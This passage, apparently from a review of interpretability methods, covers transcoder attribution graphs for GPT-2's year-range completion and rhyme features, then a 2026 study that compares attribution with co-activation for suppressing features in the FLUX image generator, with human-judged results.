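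The joint report also compares types of transcoder on GPT-2, using 260 prompts. With roughly equal numbers of parameters, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, but the difference was not dramatic. These scores don't show which type is more faithful, because shorter paths raise the score whether or not the original model uses them.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested CLTs on GPT-2's completion of year ranges, which Dunefsky and colleagues also used as a test and which other researchers had already explained by other methods. On the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the CLT features behind the prediction used a variety of rules of thumb:

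- One feature is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11. It raises larger numbers and lowers smaller ones.
- Some features raise large numbers whatever the starting year, which helps more often than it hurts.
- Another feature responds to odd starting years by raising even numbers, which is no help in this task.

The graph identified features that contribute to the right answer, but it differed somewhat from the earlier explanation, mainly because some features respond to very few starting years. The joint report attributes this narrowness to sparse training and suggests combining graphs for many years to get a more general view.

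Olah's note distinguishes unfaithful descriptions from those that are faithful but needlessly complicated. Narrow features that each handle a few years might describe the real mechanism accurately but in too many pieces. The same question arises for rhymes with "bent", where models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as "-ent". The model may combine these partial matches, or the transcoder may have split a single rhyme feature into several.

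A graph is also limited to the features that its transcoder happened to learn. In the licence example, switching to another type of transcoder removed a whole group of nodes. Comparing transcoders that differ only in their random starting weights would show how much of this variation comes from chance. Graphs of an untrained model would provide another check, since any apparent modules would have to come from the method or the text.

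### Choosing features by attribution or by co-activation

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (*DifFRACT*, 2026) compared attribution and co-activation on the same task, though in image generators, not language models. They trained transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. They tried to correct such errors by suppressing a feature that is active on red parts of the image, together with three features of the text, and varied only how they chose the text features.

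Each method produced 240 images, from eight prompts with 30 random seeds each. A person who didn't know which method had produced an image judged whether it had the requested colour and whether the object was still recognisable:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red, plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
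| Red, plus the three most distinctive compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red, plus the three that co-activate most with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red, plus three from its attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference between attribution and co-activation in the first column is not statistically significant. Attribution did better mainly because it damaged fewer objects, although the gap was smaller when a vision-language model repeated the judgements. Attribution destroyed the object in all 30 images for one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", but in only about 3 of the 210 images for the other seven prompts.

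The comparison is fairer than most because both methods used the same number of features, the same pool of candidates and the same intervention strength. However, a fixed rule selected the co-activating features, while the researchers picked the attribution features from the graph themselves. They picked them before this comparison, but had already shown that their choice worked well on three of the eight prompts. Some of attribution's advantage may therefore come from human judgement or from those three prompts. On two other image generators, attribution led by a wider margin both in producing the requested colour and in preserving the object. A vision-language model was the only judge of those results.

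Attribution edges also have a sign, which helped Mazur and colleagues turn dogs into cats in images. In the graph for a cat feature, they found a text feature that fires on "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. Suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in 1 of 36 images, and reversing the text feature alone produced none. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 of 36 images. The combined intervention used different strengths from the separate ones, so the comparison isn't exact. A co-activation graph would probably miss this link, as it misses other cases where one feature successfully suppresses another.
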